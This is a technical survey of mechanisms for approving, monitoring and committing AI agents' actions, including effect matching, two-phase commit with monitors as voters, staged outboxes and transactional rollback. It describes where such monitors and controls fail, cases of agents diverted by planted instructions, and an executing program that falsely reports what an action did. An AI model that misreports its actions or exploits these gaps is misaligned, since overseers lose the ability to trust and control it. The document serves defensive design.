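A request can match its approval exactly and still have unapproved effects. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically, also adds a notification that nobody approved. The agent's command does not mention the notification, so a check on the command would pass.

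Their system, EffectMatch, asks the application or its user to approve a list of expected changes, $A$. It then runs the command inside an open database transaction and records the actual changes, $E$. If the record is complete and $E = A$, the system commits the transaction. In the invoice example, $E$ contains an extra notification, so the system rolls back both changes. Each approval is valid for one execution, and only while the relevant state stays the same. For example, the approval lapses if someone later blocks the supplier.

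Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 business tasks with faults such as missing, duplicated and altered changes. They worked out the expected results beforehand from the request and the business rules. EffectMatch committed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 incorrect results. When they turned off the comparison, all 117 went through.

On a larger set of 206 tasks, EffectMatch committed all 618 correct runs. A simpler system that discarded the work whenever a tool reported an error lost 21 of these runs, in which the agent had recovered from the error. EffectMatch took its expected results from saved copies of earlier correct runs, which a real approver would not have. Working out the expected changes for a new task is probably the hardest part of using it.

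The researchers also compared this with judging the request alone. They prepared 38 pairs of cases with identical-looking requests, where one case in each pair would cause a hidden extra change. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 of the requests and withheld approval for 30. Each decision applied to both cases in a pair, so the model allowed 8 correct actions and 8 harmful ones, and blocked 30 of each. Chen and colleagues describe this limit for monitors that cannot distinguish two histories. Comparing the results distinguished the correct action from the harmful one in all 38 pairs.

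### Which changes should cancel an approval?

If an approval depends on too many facts, it lapses for no good reason. In some of Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the approval depended on the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had not read caused 16 refusals across the five models. In another test, all five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and the approver accepted both. The first change raised the ticket's version number, so the service refused the second. The approver may well have wanted both changes, and an approval that covered them as a pair would have avoided the refusal.

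Leaving out a fact causes the opposite problem. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes BSC-R, a system that issues a single-use token for an exact action and a chosen set of security facts, such as who gave the permission and under which policy. BSC-R checks those facts again at the last step before the action takes effect. On 10,302 proposed actions with simulated changes, it refused all 4,403 that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid.

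Shu then ran BSC-R on a broader set of 2,560 attacks from another project, CONTINUITY, and it let through 25% of the invalid effects. Many of these depended on facts that BSC-R did not check, such as where a piece of data had come from. CONTINUITY's own system let none through, though its designers had also written the tests. BSC-R reliably enforces its list of facts, as its perfect score on the first test shows, but the list was too short to cover this broader set of attacks.

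An earlier version of BSC-R refused valid actions because it also checked an internal identifier that other software sometimes regenerated without changing the permission. Shu removed that identifier from the list.

Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, separates the analysis of what an action will do from the permission to do it, because a change can affect one without affecting the other. In Wang's example, an agent prepares a refund of \$73 and a notification to an internal helpdesk. The company's current limit is \$80 per refund.

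| What happens after preparation | Analyse the effects again? | Is the action still permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the dashboard's colour theme | No | Yes, if the permission and budget are still valid |
| The refund falls to \$50 | Yes | Possibly, if the existing permission covers smaller amounts |
| The notification would go to an outside address | Yes | No |
| The company lowers its refund limit to \$40 | No | No |
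| The confirmation of the refund gets lost | No | The agent must look up what happened before trying again |

Matoi reuses the analysis where it can but checks the permission and the budget every time. Compared with a full recheck of the same compact evidence, reuse cut the total cost by only 3.5% in JavaScript and 1.8% in Python. The system covered only 5 of the 16 ordinary user tasks in a banking test. The distinction in the table is probably more useful than the saving, because a system that never reuses analysis still has to decide which changes matter.

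### When the service cannot check and write in one step

All these designs are strongest when one service can check the approval and make the change in a single step. That isn't possible for the supplier payment, because the manager's approval is in the company's system and the money is at the bank. The company can check the approval immediately before sending the request, but the manager may withdraw the approval a moment later. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate approval and ticket services, such a last-minute check caught every approval its owner had already withdrawn, but none withdrawn after the check.

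Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval service checks the approval and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact effect. The service that makes the change accepts the permit and uses it up in the same operation as the write.

Once the approval service has issued the permit, the manager can no longer stop the payment, unless the permit expires first. If the permit lasts $\tau$ seconds and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ seconds of the true time, the payment can happen up to $\tau + 2\epsilon$ seconds after the permit was issued. With a ten-second permit, the manager could withdraw approval almost ten seconds before a payment that still goes through.

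A shorter expiry reduces this risk, but some legitimate actions run out of time. When 16 programs worked on different records, about 96% of their actions finished before a 100-millisecond permit expired, and almost all finished within 300 milliseconds. When they all tried to change the same record, only one in 16 succeeded. A longer expiry did not help, because the first write changed the record's version and the other permits no longer matched.

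The bank would also have to accept such permits, and many outside services will not. For those services, EffectMatch uses weaker methods. If its gateway controls all access to a service, it can build the request from the approved changes and read back the result. If the gateway has less control, it restricts the requests that pass through it and examines whatever evidence the service provides. In both cases, EffectMatch can block the agent's later steps when the result is wrong or unknown, but it cannot undo a payment that has gone through.

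If the reply to a payment request is lost, the payment may still have succeeded, so EffectMatch records the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request automatically. Any later refund or new attempt counts as a separate action and needs its own approval. If the bank supports neither permits nor recalls, the company should tell the manager that she can withdraw her approval only until the request is sent.

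## What does two-phase commit guarantee, and can a monitor have a vote in it?

The supplier payment requires the company's ledger to record the invoice as paid, the bank to send the money, and the mail system to send the confirmation. If the bank pays and the ledger then crashes, the invoice still looks unpaid. Databases handle such cases with two-phase commit, a protocol in which no system makes its change final until all of them have voted yes. A monitor or a human reviewer could join as another voter, because a single no vote prevents all the changes from becoming final.

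### What atomicity covers

Gray names two properties of a transaction besides atomicity: durability, meaning its effects survive failures, and consistency, meaning it changes the data correctly. Two-phase commit provides atomicity across several machines and relies on each machine for durability.

Skeen (1981) explains in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* that atomicity is harder to preserve across several databases than in one. Even if each database recovers perfectly from its own log, the result can still be wrong, because one may have committed the transaction while another aborted it.

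The steps of an atomic transaction can happen at different times. Two machines cannot guarantee simultaneous action over an unreliable network, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, so two-phase commit guarantees only eventual agreement, provided that crashed machines eventually recover. The money may therefore leave the bank some time before the ledger shows it. Atomicity also doesn't ensure that the payment is correct. The transaction is still atomic if the bank pays the wrong account, the ledger records that payment, and the supplier gets a confirmation.

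### Prepare, vote, decide, complete

A program called the coordinator runs the protocol, and the systems making the changes are called participants. Skeen credits the protocol to 1970s work by Jim Gray and by Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis. Suppose for now that the ledger, the bank and the mail system all support the protocol.

1. **Prepare.** The coordinator asks each participant whether it can make its change final.
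2. **Vote.** Each participant does everything that could still fail. The ledger checks that the invoice is unpaid and locks the record, and the bank sets the money aside. A participant that can go ahead saves its change and a "yes" record to disk, then votes yes. Otherwise it votes no.
3. **Decide.** If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its own log. If a vote is no, or has not arrived in time, it aborts.
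4. **Complete.** The coordinator announces the decision. The participants make their changes final or discard them, and release their locks.

A participant has to save the "yes" record before it sends the vote. The record should include the coordinator's name and the list of participants, according to the University of Washington notes. If the ledger voted and crashed before saving the record, it would restart with no trace of the vote and might abort a payment that the bank had already made.

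A participant that votes yes promises to commit if told to, even after a crash. It also gives up the right to abort on its own, so it can neither commit nor abort until it learns the decision.

The whole transaction reaches its commit point when the coordinator writes its log entry in the third step. Before that, the coordinator can still abort, even if every vote was yes. Afterwards, the commit is what Skeen calls "an unconditional guarantee to execute the transaction to completion".

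In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) count $3N-1$ messages for $N$ participants when one of them starts the vote. That makes 8 for the ledger, the bank and the mail system, and 11 with a reviewer added. The three extra messages add almost no overhead, but waiting for the reviewer to answer can delay the transaction considerably.

### When a participant or the coordinator crashes

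If the bank crashes before voting, the coordinator aborts after a set time. When the bank restarts, it finds no "yes" record and can safely abort too. If the bank crashes after voting yes, it finds the record on restart and has to request the outcome, because the others may have committed.

A coordinator crash after the votes is harder to handle. Suppose all three participants have voted yes, and then the coordinator and the bank both fail. The coordinator may have sent the bank a commit message just before the crash, in which case the money has gone, or it may not have reached a decision. The ledger and the mail system cannot determine which happened, so neither can safely commit or abort. Both have to wait until the coordinator or the bank recovers, which is called blocking.

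The ledger has to keep the invoice locked while it waits. *Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery* notes that such locks can also delay unrelated transactions. For example, a month-end report that needs the invoice record would have to wait too.

Participants can sometimes resolve this among themselves. A participant that has received the decision can pass it on to the others. One that has not yet voted can abort, which aborts the transaction for everyone. They remain stuck only if every participant they can reach has voted yes and has not received the decision.

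If a coordinator recovers from a failure and finds no decision in its log, it aborts the transaction. *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System*, by Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, describes a version of two-phase commit called presumed abort, which requires fewer messages and log writes. Presumed abort resembles failing closed because it treats a missing record as a refusal.

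### Protocols that avoid blocking

Skeen worked out when a protocol can block. For each state $s$ that a participant can be in, let $C(s)$ be the set of states that the others might be in at the same time. A protocol never blocks if and only if two conditions hold for every $s$:

- $C(s)$ does not contain both "committed" and "aborted".
- If $C(s)$ contains "committed", a participant in state $s$ already knows that everyone voted yes.

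In two-phase commit, a participant that has voted yes and is waiting breaks both conditions. Skeen fixes this by adding a state, "prepare to commit". The coordinator tells the participants that all the votes were yes, waits for their acknowledgements, and only then tells them to commit.

If the coordinator crashes, the surviving participants choose a backup, which decides based on its own state. If the backup is still waiting, no participant has committed, so it aborts. If it is in the new state, all the votes were yes and a participant may already have committed, so it commits. Before announcing the decision, the backup moves the others into its own state, so that a second backup would decide the same way. This requires another round of messages.

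Skeen assumes that the network never fails and reliably reports which machines have crashed. Suppose the coordinator crashes after telling the bank, but not the ledger, that every vote was yes, and the connection between the bank and the ledger then breaks. Each concludes that the other has crashed. The bank commits and the ledger aborts, so the money leaves but the invoice is still marked unpaid. Skeen and Stonebraker (1983), in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, found fundamental limits on what any commit protocol can do when a network splits like this. Skeen's assumption also fits language models poorly, because a monitor that takes 40 seconds to read a long transcript looks just like one that has crashed.

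Gray and Lamport's protocol, Paxos Commit, instead uses $2F+1$ coordinators and can finish as long as $F+1$ are working, so three coordinators tolerate the loss of one. The coordinators record each participant's vote using Paxos, an algorithm by which a group of machines agrees on a single value. Two-phase commit is the special case $F=0$. If messages are slow or lost, Paxos Commit may stall, but it never lets one participant commit while another aborts. It cannot also guarantee that it will finish, because by an earlier theorem no deterministic protocol can guarantee both agreement and progress if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one process may fail.

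According to *Consus* (2016), Google's database Spanner keeps two-phase commit but replicates each participant across a group of machines, so that the participant survives the loss of some of them.

### The reviewer as a voter

Suppose the finance manager becomes a fourth voter on the supplier payment. The invoice is for \$8,000, the company's account holds \$10,000, and the coordinator waits up to 60 seconds for votes. The ledger and the bank prepare immediately.

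| Manager's answer | Outcome | Invoice locked and \$8,000 set aside for |
|---|---|---|
| Yes after 20 seconds | Payment goes ahead | About 20 seconds |
| No after 20 seconds | No payment | About 20 seconds |
| Yes after 10 minutes | No payment; the vote came too late | 60 seconds |
| No answer | No payment | 60 seconds |
| No answer, and no time limit | Undecided | Until somebody intervenes |

While the money is set aside, the company can spend only \$2,000, so a \$5,000 payroll run would fail. If approval arrives after the payment has timed out, the agent has to propose the payment again, because Gray and Lamport require an aborted transaction to stay aborted. A time limit short enough for the ledger therefore gives most people too little time to respond, while a longer one ties up the company's money.

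The manager could vote first. Gray and Lamport allow a participant to vote before the coordinator asks, so the ledger and the bank could wait for her yes vote before locking anything. But a yes vote is binding, so if the bank then took an hour to prepare, she could not withdraw her approval during that hour.

It is better for an approval service to vote on her behalf. She takes as long as she needs, and the service stores her approval. Once the ledger and the bank have prepared, the service checks that the approval is still in force and covers exactly this payment, locks the approval record and votes yes. The review might take a day, but the locks last only for the final exchange of messages. The reservation that Santos-Grueiro proposes for separate services works much like this vote, except that it expires.

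A monitor should be a voter rather than the coordinator. If a voter crashes before voting, the payment is refused and the locks are released, but if the coordinator crashes after the votes are in, the other participants may have to wait with their locks held.

In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) built an agent around such votes. The model's proposed action goes into a shared log, where monitors read it and add their votes. A separate program, the decider, counts the votes and writes "commit" or "abort", and another program executes only the actions marked "commit". If a required voter doesn't respond, the agent can stop.

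The executing program does not vote, so a "commit" in LogAct permits an action but does not guarantee that it will finish. If the program crashes partway through an action, the action may already have had effects, so the program does not automatically rerun it. The model inspects the environment and proposes a repair, which the voters vote on like any other action.

### What a monitor's yes is worth

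Two-phase commit requires a unanimous vote, but LogAct lets an administrator choose the voting rule. Suppose two monitors make independent errors, each missing 10% of harmful actions and wrongly refusing 2% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both must say yes | $0.1^2 = 1\%$ | $1-0.98^2 \approx 4\%$ |
| One yes is enough | $1-0.9^2 = 19\%$ | $0.02^2 = 0.04\%$ |

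Errors are rarely independent. In Anthropic's permission study, testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed than dangerous commands in general. A second voter may therefore help less than the multiplication suggests.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on AgentDojo with an older model. Without voters, planted text diverted the agent in 48.2% of the attack cases. A voter with fixed rules reduced this to 1.4%, and the attacks that still succeeded did not require the agent to take any action. The rules also blocked legitimate work. Adding a language model that could override them reduced the loss of ordinary task completion to 3%, though tasks took 82% longer than with no voters. The researchers had a model write the rules after studying the undefended agent's runs, so the rules would probably do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

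A monitor also cannot guarantee facts it does not control, because they may change after it votes. If it finds \$10,000 in the company's account, the balance may still fall below \$8,000 before a payment of that amount goes out. The bank can guarantee the payment because it sets the money aside. As Balakrishnan and colleagues note, a monitor can still check that the action itself takes a lock or makes its change conditional.

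A vote can be recorded correctly and still be a bad decision. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases an irreversible action only if a stored approval matches the exact content, the policy in force and the steps the workflow took. The paper states that a match does not show that the reviewer or the policy was right.

For example, one of their own tests replayed 236,532 machine-translated passages that people had reviewed before publication. One rule would have approved short, low-risk passages automatically and skipped a further 8.2% of the reviews. In about 63% of those cases, the rule's approval differed from the recorded human decision. Some of the human edits only made a passage read better, so that figure is not an error rate. Because the policy authorised the rule, its approvals could still pass every check at commit.

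### Participants that deceive

Gray and Lamport assume that a failed machine stops without acting incorrectly or losing what it has saved. Lamport and Fischer (1982), in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols*, contrast this assumption with research on Byzantine failures, in which a faulty process can send contradictory messages to two others. They also show that, in the worst case, a protocol that tolerates $k$ crashes needs at least $k+1$ successive message delays, the same minimum as for one that tolerates $k$ Byzantine failures.

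Protocols for Byzantine failures ensure that honest participants reach the same decision, but not that the information behind it is true. If a payment tool sends every participant the same report of a prepared \$8,000 payment when it has prepared one of \$80,000, the participants have no contradiction to detect, so they can all agree to commit and the ledger will be wrong.

LogAct's design assumes that the executing program may misbehave, since it runs code written by a model. The voters and the decider run on separate machines with their own identities, and the log accepts votes only from voters. This prevents the executing program from forging a vote or altering a voter. The program can still falsely report what an action did, and someone would have to compare the log with the actual files and records to find out.

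### Services that cannot promise

Most of the tools that agents use cannot vote yes. To vote yes, a service must guarantee that it can make the change, save the prepared change, and hold it until an outside coordinator decides whether to commit. A mail server either accepts a message for delivery or rejects it. A shell command starts changing files as soon as it runs. Web services usually make a change in response to a single request, and their operators have a commercial reason not to offer a separate prepare step, since a hotel that let any caller hold rooms indefinitely might soon have none left to sell.

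Some agent systems use similar names for something weaker. *Soteria* (2026) describes a "two-phase protocol" in which the system stages a tool call and runs it once a policy has approved it. The policy can check the final arguments before the call runs, but the tool doesn't guarantee in advance that it can complete the call. If the approved call fails, for example because of a network timeout, the model receives the error and can try again.

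Bindschaedler and colleagues use the word "transaction" but state that their design offers no atomic rollback. If a service fails after the approval has been recorded, their system retries with an idempotency key derived from that record. Chen and colleagues likewise offer rollback only for local state, and rely on audit or compensation for effects that have already gone out.

### Reservations and card payments

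Try-confirm-cancel, which Mohammadi and colleagues credit to Pardon and Pautasso (2014), is a partial substitute. In the "try" step, each service makes a reservation, such as a seat on a flight. If all the reservations succeed, the agent confirms them, and otherwise it cancels them. A reservation usually expires if nobody confirms it, so a crashed agent cannot block the seat forever.

The expiry also weakens the promise. Suppose an airline and a hotel both hold a reservation until noon. The agent confirms the flight a second before noon, but its confirmation of the room reaches the hotel a second after. The customer has a flight but no room. Under two-phase commit, the hotel would have had to keep the room until it heard the decision. A monitor has to answer well before the earliest expiry, so one that takes half an hour would always be too late for 15-minute reservations.

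In tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent tried to send 500 emails that should not have gone out. All 500 went out with no protection, and 400 went out with compensation alone. Their version of try-confirm-cancel blocked all 500, but the email tool needed about 50 lines of code, compared with 17 for their own system, Atomix. Try-confirm-cancel also recovered poorly from other faults. When 30% of tool calls failed in a set of 30 customer-service tasks, it completed at most 7% of them cleanly, while Atomix completed 57%.

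Card payments are divided in a similar way, though ordinary bank transfers are not. When a hotel authorises a guest's card at check-in, the card issuer sets aside part of the guest's credit, but the hotel collects the money only when it later "captures" the payment. The hotel can also release the hold or let it lapse. A monitor can check the payment between authorisation and capture, but only on the seller's side, because the seller decides when to capture. This suits a shop whose agent takes orders, but not a company whose agent pays invoices, because that company cannot count on stopping the capture once the card is authorised.

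### Two irreversible effects at unrelated services

Suppose an agent has to pay two suppliers through two unrelated banks, and the company wants both payments to go through or neither. Neither bank offers a way to reserve or reverse a payment. Whichever payment the agent makes first, the other bank can still refuse the second, perhaps because the supplier has closed the account, and the company would be left with only one payment made.

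Sending both requests at once does not help, since one bank can accept while the other refuses. A better monitor or more coordinators would not help either, because neither can supply the missing promise from the second bank. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise conclude that, for arbitrary web services and mail servers, only a commit protocol inside the tools would remove the problem. When one release succeeds and a later one keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of retries and records what went out and what did not, so that a person can deal with it.

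The original supplier payment is easier, because the bank is the only participant that cannot promise. The ledger is the company's own database and can vote. The company can store the confirmation email in that same database and have a separate program send it after the commit, an arrangement called a transactional outbox. The coordinator can then leave the bank until last:

1. The ledger prepares its entry and the stored email.
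2. The approval service votes yes for the manager.
3. The coordinator records the payment's idempotency key and sends the request to the bank.
4. If the bank accepts, the coordinator commits the ledger entry and the email. If the bank refuses, it aborts both.

The bank's answer replaces the coordinator's decision. If that answer is lost, the coordinator must query the bank for the outcome instead of presuming an abort, and the invoice stays locked until the outcome is known. The stored email can still bounce, so the outbox guarantees only that the company will keep trying to send it. This arrangement works with only one service that can refuse a request but can't promise in advance to carry it out, because such a service has to go last.

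## Can a whole task be held back until it has been reviewed?

Two-phase commit works on a set of changes that is already known. An agent's changes can't be listed at the start, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. A system can still let the agent work in isolation, collect its proposed external changes, and release them only after they have been checked as a whole. GitHub already runs some agents this way. The method suits tasks whose external effects can all wait until the end, but many tasks need at least one effect to happen earlier.

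### Harmless steps that leak a key

Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and drafts a Slack message for the engineers on call. The logs contain an API key, a password used by programs. If the key ends up in the summary, everyone in the channel will be able to see it once the message is sent.

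A blocking check on each call could approve every step, because the agent has to read the logs to find the fault, summarising them is routine, and the team expects a message. The check on the message could detect the danger only if its input showed that the text came from a log containing a key. Even a filter on outgoing messages would miss a key that an earlier command had encoded.

### How Cordon holds a task back

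Cordon, a system that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, treats the whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a private copy, so the agent can read its own edits while the real files stay unchanged. It puts outgoing actions in an effect outbox, a list of messages and requests it has not yet sent. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the permission it needs, an idempotency key and whether it has been sent.

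Cordon also records which result came from which by giving every tool result an identifier and adding a link whenever a later step uses it. In the outage example, the links run from the log to the summary and from the summary to the message.

When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the files, the outbox and the links together. Let $W$ and $D$ be the agent's writes and deletions, $E$ its external effects, and $C_t$ the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at the time of release. Cordon may release a task $T$ only under this condition:

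$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \wedge \mathrm{staged}(E) \wedge \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D).$$

To pass the check, the task must satisfy the rules in force at that moment, every outside effect must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to restore the files. If the task fails, Cordon discards the private copy and cancels the outbox. An action that needs a person's permission stays in the outbox until that person decides. The approval covers only that action and that recipient, for a limited time.

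One of Cordon's rules forbids any chain of links from a secret to a recipient not authorized to receive it. Because the rule follows the links rather than the text, it catches a key even when the key is encoded. It would also stop a summary that had dropped the key, unless the channel was cleared for secrets. Chen and colleagues do not report how often such false alarms occur.

The links are hard to get right because a language model writes from everything in its context, and the software around it cannot determine which earlier result shaped a particular sentence. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, suggest counting everything the agent has observed as an input to what it does next. This misses few links, but once an agent has read one secret, everything it writes afterwards counts as derived from it.

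### What the Cordon tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows they built themselves, combining nine types of defence with five kinds of risk, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. Cordon scored 45 out of 45, and the stand-ins for existing defences scored 14. Each workflow faced only one type of defence, so the 14 does not show how many a combination of defences would have stopped. They also defined a violation by the rules that Cordon enforces, so its perfect score mainly shows that it applies its own rules reliably.

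The researchers timed the same workflows with three ways of answering Cordon's approval requests.

| Answer to approval requests | Mean task time, with waiting | Compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, so no requests | 25.55 s | |
| Approve all | 31.35 s | 22.7% longer |
| Reject the risky ones | 23.64 s | 7.5% shorter |
| A mixture | 31.12 s | 21.8% longer |

Excluding waiting time, tasks under Cordon were 24.6% to 27.9% shorter than unprotected ones, because Cordon cut off long unsafe runs. Ordinary tasks have no unsafe runs to cut off, so they would probably not get faster. The figures imply an average wait of 12 or 13 seconds in runs where everything was approved, and a person who reads the material could easily need longer.

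Cordon did not reduce the completion rate on samples from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks. On $\tau$-bench, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent completed 100% either way.

Chen and colleagues also tested rollback in 15 trials covering five scripted failures. Cordon discarded the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds, left a median of 73 unwanted differences, and never allowed the task to resume. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials but could not repair changed file permissions. Cordon does most of its processing before anything fails, and the failed step, rollback and resumption check together took about 179 milliseconds with Cordon, compared with 100 to 111 with Git.

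### Atomix and the order of release

Atomix (Mohammadi et al., February 2026) addresses the further problem of several agents, or several attempts by one agent, working on the same things at once. It groups actions that must succeed or fail together, such as booking a flight and a hotel and emailing the confirmation. Each group goes through four steps.

1. **Record.** While the agent works, Atomix notes everything the group reads or changes.
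2. **Seal.** Once every call has returned, the surrounding software closes the group. If a tool reports another effect after that, Atomix aborts the group.
3. **Wait.** Atomix waits for earlier groups that touched the same resources to finish.
4. **Settle.** Atomix sends the held emails, applies the held file changes and accepts the bookings as final. If it aborts instead, it discards whatever it has held and cancels the bookings, starting with the latest.

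To decide how long to wait, Atomix gives each group $T$ a number $e(T)$ that marks its place in the order. Let $R(T)$ be the resources the group touched. For each resource $r$, $\mathrm{frontier}(r)$ records how far the earlier work on it is complete. The group may settle only when

$$\mathrm{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T).$$

Suppose group 7 cancels a customer's order while group 8 changes the delivery address on it. Both agents have read the order as active. Group 8 seals first, but the frontier for that order stays below 8 until group 7 has finished. Group 7 has then changed the order that group 8 read, so Atomix aborts group 8 and its agent starts again from the cancelled order. The email confirming the new address is never sent. Groups working on other orders continue in the meantime.

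Atomix makes reversible changes immediately, so other people may see a hotel booking that it later cancels. Cordon puts every outgoing action in the outbox, which prevents the premature booking but leaves the agent without a booking number.

### Invalid emails, failed calls and competing agents

Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, 100 for each of five causes: a tool failed, the system abandoned one of several parallel attempts, the agent had read outdated data, a final check vetoed the task, or a call timed out.

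| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 | Causes that let them out |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | None |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | None |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 | None |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
| Atomix with the email misclassified | 300 | Abandoned attempt, outdated data, timeout |
| Compensation alone | 400 | All except the veto |
| No protection | 500 | All |

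Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails. Checkpoint and replay can send an email a second time when it reruns the agent from an earlier state. For any one cause, a method let through either all the invalid emails or none. The totals therefore depend on how many causes a method cannot handle, and a company where most failures are timeouts would see quite different percentages.

Atomix's advantage is smaller when the aim is only to finish the task. With 30% of tool calls failing, it completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for checkpoint and replay. In 114 runs with fewer failures, the totals were 67 and 61. Both differences could be due to chance. The other methods completed at most 7% of the tasks at the 30% failure rate.

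Atomix's advantage also depended on the pattern of failures. When about a tenth of calls failed at random, the unprotected agent completed 27% of tasks and Atomix 73%. When a similar number of failures came in bursts of three, the unprotected agent completed 60% and Atomix 67%. Real outages often come in bursts, so the first comparison may overstate Atomix's advantage.

In the concurrency tests, four agents tried to make conflicting changes to the same order. Without protection, they committed about five contradictory changes per run. Locking the order during each call hardly helped, because the agent released the lock while it planned its next step. Atomix prevented all contradictory changes. Locking the order for the whole workflow did too, but the agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, and they waited even when they were working on different orders.

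A final test combined competing agents, failed calls and irreversible messages. With 10% of calls failing, Atomix finished 84% of runs cleanly and three simpler methods finished between 79% and 82%, differences that could be due to chance. Mohammadi and colleagues instead argue for Atomix because the simpler methods made agents wait, rejected more work or needed more code for each tool.

### Holding a whole run at GitHub

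GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that work on code repositories, for example fixing documentation or adding tests. Each agent can read the repository but not write to it. When it wants to post a comment or propose a code change, it adds a request to a buffer. After the agent exits, fixed rules remove any kind of request that the workflow's author has not allowed, limit the number of requests (to three proposed code changes, for instance) and strip out secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) assigns writing to the repository to a separate job, whose credentials the agent never receives.

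By default, a language model also checks the output before the run writes anything. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, if the model finds planted instructions, a leaked secret or malicious code, the run fails and writes nothing. The same happens if the check itself fails, for example because of a network error.

This holds the whole run, but the model does not examine the whole history. GitHub lists the model's inputs as the workflow's instructions, the requested outputs and the code changes. In the outage example, those would include the message but not the log, so an encoded key might still get past the model. Waiting until the end does not fix this weakness, but Cordon's record of links addresses it.

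### Agentic transactions

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) proposes that agent systems should offer the same four guarantees as databases: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability (ACID). Isolation means that transactions running at the same time do not interfere with one another.

Their own agent analyses data in short cycles. In each cycle, it explores the files, runs code and checks the result. If the check fails, the system discards that cycle's files and conversation, and the agent tries again. As part of the check, a small language model is used to measure how probable the agent's decision looks with and without the evidence it gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the decision probably doesn't rest on it.

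On 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same Qwen model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller, at 77.4% compared with 74.2%. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts stay in the agent's files and memory, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Discarding bad work therefore seems to help an agent finish its task. The tests involved no payments or messages, so they provide no evidence about holding back irreversible effects.

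EffectMatch, which Zhang and colleagues published in September, works on one approved operation at a time. Before the operation starts, EffectMatch looks for every way the operation could make a lasting change, and it refuses to run if there is one it can neither watch nor block. When it rejects a result, it saves the rejection where later steps must read it, because they might otherwise rely on the command's own report of success.

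| System | What it treats as one unit | What decides whether to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | A whole task | Rules about secrets, authority and the size of changes |
| GitHub's workflows | A whole run | Fixed rules and a language model |
| Atomix | Actions that must succeed or fail together | The order of earlier work, and a further check if somebody adds one |
| Sun and colleagues' agent | One cycle of exploring, running and checking | Errors, measures of confidence and a model's feedback |
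| EffectMatch | One approved operation | A match between actual and approved changes |

A longer unit gives the check more to examine but delays the unit's actions for longer. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest group of actions that must settle together, which is usually one phase of the work and not an entire long task. That size is sensible for recovering from failures, but it could be too small to catch the leaked key, because the agent might read the log in one phase and write the message in another.

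When agents work in teams, even a whole task can be too small a unit to review. In October, Mraz and colleagues described coding agents that each completed their own part correctly but broke the program together, because one had deleted something that another's code relied on. A reviewer who checked each agent's work separately would have had no reason to object. Running the agents in parallel took about 40% less time than running them in sequence but caused such conflicts. When the researchers gave the failed plan back to the planner, it identified the missing dependencies, and its revised plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the agents in sequence.

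### If a tool has the wrong label

A developer who connects a tool to Atomix declares which resources the tool touches and what class of effects it has. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced one kind of mistake at a time, with 200 trials for each. When the resource description was too narrow, 66 trials ended in contradictory changes. When the effect class was wrong, 17 irreversible effects got out. When a compensation was missing, 35 got out, though Atomix raised an alert. A resource description that was too broad only made other work wait. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose the broader description and treat the effect as irreversible.

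The designers reply that the labels are short. Each of Atomix's 20 connected tools needs about 17 lines of code, which a second person could review. Mohammadi and colleagues leave automatic testing of the labels to future work.

Cordon relies less on labels for files, because it runs commands in a sandbox and records the changes they make. For outside services, it needs a description of each tool's effects. It either rejects a tool that lacks one or lets it run and records a violation, but only rejection prevents harm.

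An agent that acts only when it is confident still needs labels showing which actions are irreversible. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated an agent that runs predicted tool calls early to save time. When the agent ran risky calls only above a confidence threshold of 0.7, it still committed 40 bad actions. When it postponed every call declared to have irreversible effects, it committed none, but delayed about 41 correct calls in each stream of 400. The design guarantees that no bad actions are committed, as long as the declarations are correct.

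### When the agent needs a real reply

An agent can usually carry on after being told that its email is waiting for review. But if it has asked the system to create an issue (a report of a problem in the code), it may be unable to continue without the issue's number. GitHub solves this by giving the agent a temporary identifier to use in later comments. The job that creates the issue and posts the comments then replaces the identifier with the real number.

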